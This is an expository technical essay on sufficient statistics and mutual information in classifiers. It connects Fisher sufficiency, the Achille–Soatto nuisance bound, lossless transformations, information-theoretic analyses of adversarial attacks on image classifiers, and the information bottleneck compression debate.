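Sufficiency in Fisher's sense requires more than preserving accuracy. With three equally reliable sensors, the majority vote determines the best guess but not the label probabilities.

The word "sufficient" has been used in two senses. *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information* (Soatto, 2008) calls a statistic sufficient if using it leaves the risk unchanged. The majority vote meets this definition if the only task is to make as few errors as possible. Soatto's later work with Achille requires the features to keep all of the input's mutual information with the label, which the majority vote does not. Training for accuracy alone does not reward a classifier for keeping more than its best guess, which often contains less information than a minimal sufficient statistic in the second sense.

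The dimension of a statistic is separate from how much information it discards. Writing the three readings as a single number from 0 to 7 reduces three dimensions to one without discarding anything. The same is possible in principle for pictures, since one real number with unlimited decimals can encode any list of real numbers. A minimal sufficient statistic can also have many dimensions. With 1,000 classes, it may need 999 probabilities, with the last one fixed because they all sum to 1. Achille and Soatto therefore minimise the information in a representation and point out that its dimension need not be small.

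In Turgeman and Tirer's model, with classes centred on μ and −μ, the label probabilities depend on the input only through the weighted sum μ₁x₁ + … + μ_d x_d, so this sum is a minimal sufficient statistic. The processing step that kept 1,000 of the 2,000 numbers was also sufficient, but far from minimal.

*Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* notes that, apart from irregular cases, only the exponential family of distributions has a sufficient statistic for a parameter whose number of values stays fixed as observations accumulate. For a label with m possible values, however, m−1 probabilities are always enough, although computing them may be very hard.

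Softmax, which converts a network's logits to probabilities, gives the same result if we add the same constant to every logit. If those probabilities were exactly right, the logits would be sufficient, and minimal apart from that constant. Even if the probabilities are wrong, the logits might still be sufficient, because a different conversion could recover the right probabilities.

### A limit on nuisance information

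Besides the label, the features may carry information about nuisances such as lighting. Achille and Soatto proved a limit on how much. Let N be a nuisance that affects the features only through the input. If Z is sufficient for Y, then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the information that the features carry about the input beyond what the label requires.

The proof begins with the pair (Y,N). Both members affect the features only through the input, so the data-processing inequality gives I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X). By the chain rule,

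I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N) ≤ I(Z;X).

Because the label and the nuisance are independent, H(Y|N) = H(Y). Knowing N as well as Z cannot increase the uncertainty about the label, so

I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y).

Sufficiency means that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). We can therefore replace I(Z;Y|N) in the earlier inequality by I(X;Y), and rearranging gives the bound.

Achille and Soatto also show that the bound is nearly exact for some nuisance. With a discrete label, one can always describe the input as a function of the label and some nuisance N, even if nobody has a name for that nuisance. For this N,

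I(Z;N) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) − ε,

where ε lies between 0 and H(Y|X). If the input fixes the label, ε is zero. Among sufficient features, the minimal ones then carry the least information about this all-embracing nuisance, and when I(Z;X) = I(X;Y) they carry none about any nuisance.

In the sensor example, the nuisance is the pattern of errors, meaning which of the three sensors are wrong. The coin and the pattern together determine every reading.

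| Features | Bits about the input | Bits about the coin | Bits about the pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three readings | 2.269 | 0.862 | 1.269 |
| Number of readings equal to 1 | 1.841 | 0.862 | 0.841 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.816 | 0 |

For the count, the bound is 1.841 − 0.862 = 0.979 bits and the actual value is 0.841 bits. The difference, 0.138 bits, is H(Y|X), so ε has its largest possible value here. Replacing the readings with the count removes 0.428 bits of information about the errors and none about the coin.

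The majority vote carries no information about the pattern of errors, because with a fair coin either outcome is equally likely for every pattern. However, it is not sufficient. When the input leaves some doubt about the label, features that keep all the input's information about the label may also have to keep some about nuisances. Achille and Soatto allow for this by calling sufficient features "maximally insensitive" to a nuisance if they carry as little information about it as possible.

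A nuisance must be independent of the label, so the term is narrower here than in everyday use. If garbage trucks usually appear on streets and lions on grass, the background is not independent of the label, and the bound does not apply to it. Achille and Soatto considered a looser definition, under which a nuisance is anything that adds no information about the label once the input is known. They rejected it because, when the input determines the label, everything would count as a nuisance, even the shape of the lion.

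Achille and Soatto also conclude that if the last layer of a multi-layer network is sufficient, it carries no more information about a nuisance than any earlier layer does. The last layer is sufficient only if training succeeds, which they warn becomes harder as networks grow. For continuous features without noise, I(Z;X) is usually infinite, so the bound sets no limit.

### Lossless transformations

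In *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) call a transformation universally lossless if applying it to the input leaves the minimum Bayes risk unchanged for every loss function. They prove that this holds exactly when the transformation is sufficient. They think the result was probably already known, but could not find it stated in this form.

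If the features are sufficient, they give the same label probabilities as the full input, so the best decision and its average loss are also the same. Conversely, if the features are not sufficient, they give the wrong probability for some set of labels on some inputs, and one can construct a loss function that penalises this error.

The majority vote is an example. Suppose that guessing 1 when the coin shows 0 carries a penalty of 20, and the opposite mistake carries a penalty of 1. Given the count, the best rule is to guess 1 only if all three sensors report 1, which gives an average penalty of about 0.15. Given only the majority vote, the best rule is to follow it, which gives an average penalty of about 0.29.

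#### Testing for sufficiency

Researchers who do not know the true probabilities have to judge sufficiency from examples. Györfi and colleagues construct a test for this purpose. It divides the possible inputs, labels and features into small cubes, A, B and C, and counts how many examples fall into each combination. If P̂ is the observed share of examples, the test statistic is

L = Σ |P̂(A,B,C) − P̂(A,C) P̂(B,C)/P̂(C)|,

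with the sum over all combinations. The second term is the share we would expect if the input and the label were independent given the features. The test rejects sufficiency if L exceeds a threshold that shrinks as examples accumulate. Under the theorem's conditions, it makes only finitely many mistakes, with probability 1, however long one continues to collect examples.

One condition is that the distribution of inputs given the features changes gradually as the features change. This condition is needed only to prove that the test eventually stops rejecting sufficient features. Taken literally, the condition excludes noiseless features that vary continuously, because two different feature values always come from disjoint sets of inputs, however close the values are.

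The test is also impractical for pictures. The cubes have to shrink slowly enough that they still contain examples, and they have to shrink more slowly in higher dimensions. For an ImageNet picture of 150,528 numbers, with 1,000 logits as features, the cube sizes that Györfi and colleagues suggest would require more than 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ examples just to split the range of each number in two. Györfi and colleagues leave open whether a test could work without any conditions, and how to search efficiently for the smallest lossless selection of input variables.

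#### Small losses of information

Features that lose only a little information should do almost as well as the input. Let c be the largest possible loss. Györfi and colleagues show that the minimum Bayes risk with features Z exceeds the minimum with the input X by at most

(c/√2) √(I(Y;X) − I(Y;Z)),

where the information is in natural units, or nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). For error rates, c is 1, so losing b bits raises the lowest possible error by at most 0.589√b.

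A short proof credited to Or Ordentlich compares the real input with a replacement drawn at random, without looking at the label, from the inputs with the same features. No rule applied to the replacement can beat the best rule for the features alone, because the replacement is generated from the features. I(Y;X|Z) measures how much the real input and its replacement differ in their relation to the label. Pinsker's inequality uses this quantity to bound how much any probability, and hence the average loss, can differ between the two cases.

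The bound can be very loose. The majority vote loses 0.047 bits, so the bound allows its lowest error to be 12.7 percentage points above the count's, but the two errors are equal. A single sensor loses 0.331 bits, so the bound allows 33.9 points of extra error, but the actual increase is 7.2. The bound guarantees at most one extra point of error only if the features lose no more than about 0.0003 bits.

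Györfi and colleagues extend the result to some unbounded losses, such as squared error. In *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025) replace mutual information with related measures and obtain tighter bounds in some of their examples. All these bounds apply to averages over the distribution of inputs and labels, so features can satisfy them and still lose most of the label information for a rare input.

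## The argument that discarded information helps an adversary

An adversary can supply inputs that are rare or impossible in the training distribution, and features that are sufficient for that distribution may lose label information on exactly those inputs. The argument that this makes classifiers vulnerable has four premises:

1. The input contains the same label information in several places.
2. Training leaves the classifier with only the features it needs for the training distribution.
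3. Later stages of the classifier cannot recover label information that the features have dropped.
4. An adversary can alter the kept features while the dropped parts of the input still show the true label.

If all four hold, an adversary can fool the classifier by changing only the few things its answer depends on. The altered input still contains the evidence for the right answer, but the classifier cannot use it.

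Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Trust but Verify*, proposed a version of this argument under the name "feature compression". They reasoned that pictures and recordings contain a lot of redundancy and depend on many variables unrelated to the label, so efficient classifiers often remove both. Three members of the group continued this work in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (Yi, Mudumbai and Xu, 2020), adding that compression helps a classifier generalise to new inputs but makes it insensitive to everything it did not need in training, including evidence about the label. The logic of the argument can be checked without settling the empirical question of whether training has this effect.

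### What sufficient features can lose

Sufficient features lose no label information, so they may seem to leave an adversary nothing to exploit. But they are sufficient only for a particular distribution, and an attack changes the distribution. Let X′ be the attacked input and Z′ = h(X′) its features. The features still depend on the label only through the input, so Y → X′ → Z′ is a Markov chain, and the identity behind the data-processing inequality gives

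I(Y;X′|Z′) = I(Y;X′) − I(Y;Z′).

This is the label information that the attacked input contains but its features lack. It is zero in training if the features are sufficient, but it can be positive under attack because information that was redundant in training may no longer be redundant.

Suppose the three sensors from the earlier example never make mistakes, so the input is always 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1. One classifier uses only the first reading and another takes the majority vote. Each feature carries 1 bit about the coin, and each is a minimal sufficient statistic because the input fixes the label. No test on the training distribution could tell the two classifiers apart. They differ only on inputs such as 0, 1, 1, which never occur in training.

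Now an adversary flips the first reading with probability q, whatever its value. The other two readings still show the coin, so the attacked input carries 1 bit and the majority vote is always right. The first reading carries only 1 − H₂(q) bits. The table shows the effect on the classifier that relies on the first reading.

| Chance of a flip | Bits in the first reading | Bits lost | Error of the fixed classifier | Error after refitting |
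|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.469 | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.469 | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the adversary flips the reading half the time, the features carry no information about the coin and the loss is a full bit, as the argument predicts. When the adversary flips it every time, the reading is always the opposite of the coin, so it carries 1 bit and the loss is zero, yet the classifier is always wrong. Mutual information measures what a decoder could extract if it were refitted to the attacked inputs, and that decoder would reverse every answer. A real adversary usually attacks a classifier that is already fixed, so the most damaging attack may destroy no information.

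The example also shows that minimality alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. The majority vote is as minimal as the first reading, since both reduce three numbers to one, but no single flip changes the vote's result. For the argument to work, "only the features it needs" must mean that the classifier depends on few parts of the input, which is different from having a minimal sufficient statistic.

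The redundancy also has to be complete for features taken from a few parts of the input to be sufficient. With sensors that are wrong 10% of the time, the second and third readings add 0.331 bits to the first, so a classifier that ignores them loses information even in training. Its features could be good enough for classification without being sufficient statistics. Yi and colleagues describe the hypothesis this way in their 2020 paper, as keeping enough information for "sufficiently accurate classification" when there is no attack.

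Even features that use every sensor can lose information under attack. The number of readings equal to 1 is a minimal sufficient statistic for the original coin when all three noisy sensors are equally reliable. Suppose an adversary replaces the first reading with an independent coin toss. The other two readings still carry 0.742 bits about the original coin, but the count carries only 0.585. The remaining 0.157 bits are lost because the count doesn't record which sensor disagreed, and this matters once one reading is random.

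### Going back to the full input

The data-processing inequality rules out recovering discarded information only for stages that receive nothing but the features. Yi and colleagues based a defence on this in 2019. Their check compares the actual input with the closest legitimate input that has the predicted label, and raises an alarm if the distance is abnormally large. For example, the classifier that uses only the first perfect sensor outputs 1 when the readings are 1, 0, 0. The only legitimate input with that label is 1, 1, 1, which differs from the readings in two places. The label 0 would fit better, since 0, 0, 0 differs in only one.

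The check works because the ignored readings still indicate the correct label. For pictures, the check needs a model that can generate all the ways a lion might look, and searching through them can take a lot of computation. Yi and colleagues therefore also propose checking the label against selected properties of the input rather than all of it.

Discarding information can also protect a classifier, depending on what the adversary can alter. If the adversary can alter only the first sensor, a classifier that uses only the third is safe. Compressing images before classification shows both effects. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that earlier studies found compression can remove fine-grained perturbations and partly block attacks designed for the uncompressed image. But it finds that when the attack takes compression into account, compression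 makes perturbations of the same size much more effective.

### Adversaries who know the label

An attack that works only from the input gives the Markov chain Y → X → X′, so it cannot increase the information about the label. An adversary who also knows the label breaks this chain. Suppose the sensors are wrong 10% of the time, and an adversary who has seen the coin always sets the first reading to the wrong value. The first reading is then always the opposite of the coin, so the attacked input determines the coin, and the information rises from I(Y;X) = 0.862 bits to I(Y;X′) = 1 bit.

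The fixed classifiers still do worse. The one that uses the first reading is always wrong. The majority vote is wrong whenever at least one of the other sensors is, so its error rises from 2.8% to 19%. The formula for the loss remains valid, since it requires only that the features depend on the label through the attacked input. But a high value of I(Y;X′) no longer means that the attack was weak. This problem does not arise if the input determines the label, because an adversary who sees the input then learns nothing more from the label.

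### The size of a change

Mutual information also ignores scale. Multiplying a feature by 1,000 doesn't change the information it carries, because dividing by 1,000 restores the original. The same is true of the input. If pictures of lions and garbage trucks are equally common, a pixel that is white in every lion picture and black in every garbage truck picture carries 1 bit about the class. A pixel whose brightness differs between the classes by a single step out of 255 also carries 1 bit. An adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 could change the second pixel to the other class's value, but not the first.

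Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, regard mutual information's invariance to the scale of the features as an advantage. If a measure of robustness depended on scale, dividing any feature by a large constant would improve its score. Their measure is the largest drop in mutual information between the input and its features that an adversary can cause when there is a limit on how far each input can be moved. The size of the change affects the measure only through this limit.

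They use the data-processing inequality and Fano's inequality to bound the error of every classifier built on those features. With m equally common labels, the error under attack is at least

1 − (I_min + 1)/log₂ m,

where I_min is the smallest value of I(X′;Z′), in bits, that the adversary can bring about. With two labels the bound is never above zero, so it gives no guarantee for the sensors.

The bound can also miss severe attacks because I(X′;Z′) includes information about nuisances. Features that carry 20 bits about the lighting and nothing about the label would satisfy it easily. The same proof gives a stronger bound with I(Y;Z′) in place of I(X′;Z′), since the features cannot carry more information about the label than about the input they are computed from.

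### Attacks that minimise label information

Yi and colleagues asked in 2020 how much label information an adversary can remove from an input. The adversary sees the input X and its label Y, and adds a perturbation E to obtain X′ = X + E. The best attack minimises I(Y;X′), the mutual information between the label and the perturbed input, subject to a limit D on the average of ‖E‖², the squared length of the perturbation. This objective does not depend on any classifier. By the data-processing inequality, no features computed from X′ can recover label information that the attack has removed, so a successful attack works against every classifier.

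An adversary who knows the label can destroy the information in a sensor's reading with fewer changes. If a sensor reports the result of a coin toss with 90% accuracy, an adversary who doesn't know the result can make the reading independent of it by flipping the reading half the time. An adversary who knows the result can flip only correct readings, and doing so in 40% of all cases is enough to reduce the accuracy to 50%.

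The main results are for quantities that follow a normal distribution, so the "label" is a number to be estimated and not a class. If Y has variance 1 and the adversary attacks a perfect copy of it, the least information that can remain is

½ log₂(1/D) bits, for D up to 1.

With D = 0.5 this is 0.5 bits. Random noise with the same average squared size would leave 0.79 bits. The attack removes more information because the perturbation partly cancels the signal in addition to adding noise. At D = 1 the adversary can cancel the signal completely.

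With n perfect copies of Y, the minimum becomes

½ log₂(n/D) bits, for D up to n.

For D = 0.5, this is 0.5 bits with one copy, 1.29 with three and 3.82 with a hundred. The adversary has to alter every copy, because a single untouched copy would reveal Y exactly. With more copies, the same total alteration is therefore divided among more of them. Yi and colleagues take this as support for the feature-compression hypothesis.

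The advantage depends on the limit applying to all the copies together. If the adversary may instead change each copy by an average squared amount D, the total allowance for n copies is nD, and the remaining information is ½ log₂(1/D) regardless of n. An ℓ∞ limit on pictures works this way because it restricts each pixel separately, so extra identical copies would help against an ℓ₂ limit but not an ℓ∞ limit.

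Their general theorem covers m independent quantities observed through n weighted sums. For randomly chosen weights, with m = 50 and D fixed at 2.5, they calculated that the remaining information rose from about 6 to about 120 as n increased from 5 to 45, but only from about 150 to 200 as n increased from 55 to 95. The first increase comes mostly from new information rather than redundancy, because with fewer sums than quantities, each added sum covers something the others did not. Once there are at least 50 sums, they already determine all 50 quantities, so the second increase better measures the contribution of redundancy.

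The theorem compares inputs that contain different numbers of copies, whereas the feature-compression hypothesis compares classifiers that use different numbers of copies from the same input. We can connect the two by treating the copies a classifier uses as its input. An adversary who knows that a classifier relies on one copy can use the whole allowance on that copy, leaving ½ log₂(1/D) bits in the classifier's features, while the best attack on all n copies would leave ½ log₂(n/D) bits. This supports the hypothesis when the copies are perfect and the decoder is refitted to the attack, but it doesn't give the error of a classifier fixed before the attack.

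### The lowest possible loss under attack

Another approach, which doesn't use mutual information, is to find the lowest error that any classifier can achieve against an adversary. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019), the adversary receives an input and its true label, changes the input within a limit, and passes the result to a classifier that is already fixed. If the adversary can turn a picture of a lion and a picture of a truck into the same picture, no classifier can get both right, because it has to give the same answer in both cases.

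The theorem extends this to all the examples in two equally common classes. Pair up the examples so that as large a share M of the pairs as possible consists of two inputs that the adversary can make identical. The lowest possible error is then

M/2.

With the perfect sensors, the only pair is 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1. An adversary limited to one flip cannot make the two inputs identical, so the lowest error is zero, which the majority vote achieves. An adversary allowed two flips can turn both inputs into 0, 1, 1, and then no classifier can do better than 50%.

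Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the model that Turgeman and Tirer later used, with classes centred on μ and −μ and normal noise of standard deviation σ. If an adversary can move each input by an ℓ₂ distance of at most ε, the lowest possible error is Q((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ) for ε up to ‖μ‖. With the values from Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, an adversary who can move each input by up to a third of ‖μ‖ raises the lowest possible error from 22.7% to 30.9%.

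For other kinds of limit, the best classifier itself can depend on ε. Suppose that an input consists of two numbers, centred on 1 and 0.2 for one class and on −1 and −0.2 for the other, with σ = 1. Without an adversary, the best classifier uses both numbers and has an error of 15.4%. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the adversary can shift the second number by more than the distance from its centre to zero. The best classifier then ignores that number and has an error of 24.2%, whereas the classifier that was best without an adversary has an error of 25.2%. Discarding information that was useful in training therefore reduces the error under attack, contrary to what the example with perfect sensors might suggest.

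Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, extended the method to classifiers that output probabilities. They draw a graph with one point for each labelled example and connect two examples from different classes if the adversary can make them identical. Let q_v be the probability that the classifier is sure to give the true label of example v, whatever the adversary does. For connected examples u and v,

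q_u + q_v ≤ 1,

because the classifier has only one set of probabilities for the input they share. The lowest possible loss is the minimum of Σ p_v log(1/q_v) under these constraints, where p_v is the probability of example v. For two equally common examples with a connection between them, the best choice is q = ½ for both, and the loss is 1 bit.

On 5,000 training pictures per class, this minimum stays at zero up to an ℓ₂ limit of about 3.0 for the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 4.0 for two CIFAR-10 classes. Changes within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 are smaller than this. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so if they run from 0 to 1, such a change has an ℓ₂ size of at most 1.74. For these samples, the attacked pixels therefore still determine the label, as the argument requires, and trained classifiers' errors are not due to missing information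 in the input.

That conclusion may not extend to new pictures. Bhagoji and colleagues warn that the optimal classifier for the sample may generalise badly, and found that the minimum loss rose as they included more examples. In simulations with normal distributions, the gap between the minimum loss for a sample and the true minimum grew with the number of dimensions.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to more than two classes. An adversary may be able to make inputs from three or more classes identical, so the graph needs connections that join more than two inputs. Finding the exact minimum takes so much computation that the paper also presents faster methods that give a range for it.

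### Bounds for a given set of features

The bounds so far apply to classifiers that can use the whole input. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, calculate the lowest loss for classifiers that use only given features h. They now connect two examples if the adversary can give them the same features, even if the altered inputs still differ. The difference between this minimum loss and the minimum for the full input shows how much robustness is lost by using only h.

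With perfect sensors and one flip, the minimum loss is zero for both the full input and the majority vote. With only the first reading, it is 1 bit, because a single flip can make the first reading of 0, 0, 0 match that of 1, 1, 1. The best classifier for that feature guesses at random and has an error of 50%. This is better than the 100% error of the classifier that outputs the reading, but worse than the zero error that refitting achieved, because the adversary now chooses the flip after the classifier is fixed.

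The corresponding measure of robustness for two inputs u and v from different classes is the smallest limit at which the adversary can give them the same features:

ε*(u,v) = min max(‖u′ − u‖, ‖v′ − v‖), over all u′ and v′ with h(u′) = h(v′).

This measures changes to the input, so rescaling the features doesn't change it. It therefore meets Zhu and colleagues' requirement and still measures how large a perturbation has to be. If no two inputs have the same features, it is half the distance between u and v, because the adversary's best option is to move both to the midpoint.

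For linear features and an ℓ₂ limit, Bhagoji and colleagues show that ε* is half the distance between u and v after leaving out the directions that the features ignore. Suppose two inputs differ by 1 in each of 100 numbers. Their distance is 10, so an adversary needs a limit of 5 to make them identical. A limit of 0.5 is enough if the classifier's only feature is one of the 100 numbers, but the adversary still needs a limit of 5 if the only feature is the sum of all 100. Both classifiers reduce 100 dimensions to one, but the sum keeps the direction in which the inputs differ.

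Nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can reduce ε* further. The inputs (1, 4) and (9, −5) are 12.04 apart, so without a ReLU an adversary needs a limit of 6.02 to make them identical. With a ReLU applied to each number, a limit of 5 is enough. The adversary moves the first input to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5), and the ReLU turns both into (4, 0). Functions that always give different numbers different outputs, such as the sigmoid, don't have this effect.

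Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to small networks trained on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. In a fully connected network, the first layer reduced 784 pixel values to 300 numbers, and the minimum loss rose there. The first ReLU raised it considerably more. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide had higher minimum losses. A convolutional first layer, which produces more numbers than it receives, did not raise the minimum. Adversarial training generally lowered it. The search may miss some pairs of inputs that an adversary could merge, so the true minimum may be higher.

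These results fit the claim that discarding information makes a classifier more vulnerable, and Bhagoji and colleagues suggest keeping the features at least as high-dimensional as the input. But the example with the sum shows that removing dimensions does not always reduce robustness, so the loss of robustness in their networks must depend on which directions the layers remove as well as how many. The method is also too slow for the much deeper networks used on ImageNet, and it does not cover networks with attention, which many newer image classifiers use.

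## Whether trained networks keep only what they need

The second premise of the argument is that a trained classifier keeps only the features it needs for the training distribution. In its strictest form, this means that the network computes something close to a minimal sufficient statistic. Designers don't usually train networks explicitly to do this, so the premise holds only if it is a side effect of ordinary training. Researchers have tried to test this by measuring how much information each layer has about the network's input.

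### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to shorten a signal without losing what matters in it. A transcript of a speech, for example, has far less entropy than the recording but keeps all the words. What matters depends on the purpose, so they specify it with a second variable, which for a classifier is the label. The best features are then those that minimise

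I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β is the number of bits about the input that one is willing to keep for each bit about the label. The features may include a random step. If β is zero, the best choice is to give every input the same features. As β increases, it pays to distinguish more inputs.

For the three sensors that are each wrong 10% of the time, we can compare four sets of features:

| Features | Bits about the input | Bits about the coin | Best of the four when β is |
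|---|---|---|---|
| The same output every time | 0 | 0 | below 1.23 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.816 | between 1.23 and 18 |
| Number of readings equal to 1 | 1.841 | 0.862 | above 18 |
| All three readings | 2.269 | 0.862 | never |

The count is the minimal sufficient statistic, but it scores best on the bottleneck objective only when β, the weight on label information, is large enough for 0.047 extra bits about the coin to outweigh 0.841 extra bits about the input. For smaller β, features that are not sufficient score better.

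Tishby and colleagues also derived an equation for the best features:

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β D(x,z)) / c(x).

Here c(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and D(x,z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the label probabilities given the input x are from those given the features z. The equation depends on the input only through its label probabilities, so inputs with equal label probabilities get the same feature probabilities. As β grows without limit, the features have to keep all the label information, and features that do this with the least information about the input are a minimal sufficient statistic.

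Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, describe the bottleneck as a way to find approximate minimal sufficient statistics. An exact minimal sufficient statistic must distinguish pictures whose label probabilities differ even slightly. With a moderate β, the bottleneck can merge such pictures and lose almost no information about the label.

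### What ordinary training rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of log₂(1/q(y|z)), where q(y|z) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, split this loss into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + average divergence of q(y|z) from p(y|z).

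The first part falls when the features carry more information about the label, and the second falls when the remaining layers use that information to produce more accurate probabilities. Neither part depends on what else the features contain. With the noisy sensors, a network that keeps all three readings can therefore reach the same minimum loss, 0.138 bits, as one that keeps only the count.

The network's final output is an exception. At the minimum cross-entropy loss, the output probabilities equal the true label probabilities, which are a minimal sufficient statistic. Training therefore pushes the output towards minimality but does not limit how much surplus information the earlier layers hold.

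Kolchinsky and colleagues measured this surplus on MNIST, using a network with a narrow layer of only two neurons. They added random noise to that layer to keep its mutual information with the input finite. After training with cross-entropy alone, the layer carried about 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about the picture, although identifying the digit takes only 3.3 bits. When they added even a small penalty on I(X;Z), the layer's outputs formed ten tight clusters, one per digit, and the surplus almost disappeared. The network could therefore represent nearly minimal features, but ordinary training did not produce them.

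Their paper also shows that the bottleneck is less informative when the input determines the label. A copy of the label is then optimal for every β above 1, so varying β doesn't produce a range of trade-offs. At β = 1, features that output the label with some probability and a constant otherwise are just as good. An optimal score therefore doesn't show that the features represent manes or faces.

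If a network classifies all its training pictures correctly, Fano's inequality implies that its last layer has all the label information in those pictures. The data-processing inequality implies that every earlier layer has it too. The layers can then differ only in how much other information about the pictures they hold.

### The compression phase

The claim that networks compress their inputs without being explicitly trained to comes from small experiments by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, so the input had an entropy of 12 bits. The patterns fell into 64 groups, and the label depended only on the group. A minimal sufficient statistic therefore had an entropy of at most 6 bits.

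They trained networks with up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, and repeated the experiment 50 times with different starting weights and training samples. Most neurons used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which converts any number to one between −1 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. To calculate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal intervals, called bins, and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into.

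With 85% of the patterns as training data, the layers' information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the data. Their information about the input then fell slowly over thousands more passes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting and compression phases. When they used only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the label information.

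They attributed compression to randomness in the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. After about 350 passes through the training data, the differences between batches' updates outweighed the average update. They argued that the weights then wandered at random among settings with low error, and that this favoured layers with less information about the input. They concluded that deep networks find approximate minimal sufficient statistics. If this held for image classifiers, it would come close to establishing the second premise. But they measured information only in small artificial problems. On MNIST, they checked whether the updates changed in the same way but did not measure compression.

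Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training. ReLU networks trained on MNIST did not compress either, although the group estimated information there with a different method.

They explained the difference with a single neuron that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight. When the weight is small, the input falls on the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, so increasing the weight spreads the outputs over more bins and raises the measured information. When the weight is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are in use and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU sends half of the inputs to zero, but it has no upper limit, so the other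 half spread out further as the weight grows and the measured information keeps rising. Weights usually grow during training, which would produce a compression phase with tanh but not with the ReLU.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes the compression. They trained tanh networks on all the examples at once, which removes the differences between batches, and found comparable compression. Compression also did not consistently accompany good performance on new inputs, since some networks performed well without compressing and others compressed but did not perform well.

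One of their experiments does support a limited form of compression. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers (those between input and output) lost information about that part during training, even though their total information about the input could increase. They lost it while the network was learning the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards.

Later work has found compression in more settings. According to the survey in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress if the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information. The survey also describes a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases using another estimation method,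 and notes that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected the way Saxe and colleagues estimated information. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the estimation methods measure.

### Information that cannot change

In many of the disputed networks, the true mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and a layer Z could not have fallen. Amjad and Geiger proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) that if the inputs vary continuously and the network adds no noise, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The theorem covers tanh and similar functions, and also the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers but does not set them to zero.

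A real number can hold unlimited information in its decimal digits. Two inputs may produce outputs as close as 0.99998 and 0.99999, but someone who could measure the outputs with perfect precision could still tell the inputs apart. The ordinary ReLU can keep the information finite because it turns all negative numbers into exactly zero.

With a finite set of inputs, the information is finite but usually constant. Small changes to the weights rarely make two different inputs produce exactly the same output, so the layer still identifies each input. For the 4,096 patterns used by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, almost any setting of a tanh network's weights gives every hidden layer the full 12 bits before, during and after training.

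*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this by repeating the calculation with smaller bins. The curves approached a constant 12 bits, so the fall in the original graphs came from rounding the outputs. Saxe and colleagues had already pointed out that the choice of bins is somewhat arbitrary, since the network does not round anything.

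The bins still recorded a real change, because if many outputs move into the same bin, they have moved closer together, even though they remain distinct. To study this change without arbitrary bins, Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks that add a little normally distributed noise to every hidden neuron. Outputs much closer together than the size of the noise then become indistinguishable, so the mutual information can fall.

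They illustrate this with a single noisy tanh neuron and four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. Early in training, the four outputs move apart. If the inputs are equally common and their outputs are all distinguishable, the neuron carries 2 bits about the input. As the weight grows, the three outputs from the first class move towards −1 and merge. The information then falls towards 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label.

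The same thing happened in a noisy version of the original tanh network, which was 97% accurate on test data. As training continued, inputs from the same class formed tight clusters and the information fell. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a constraint on its weights that kept most neurons away from the flat ends of the tanh curve. The clusters did not form, the compression almost vanished, and accuracy was 98%.

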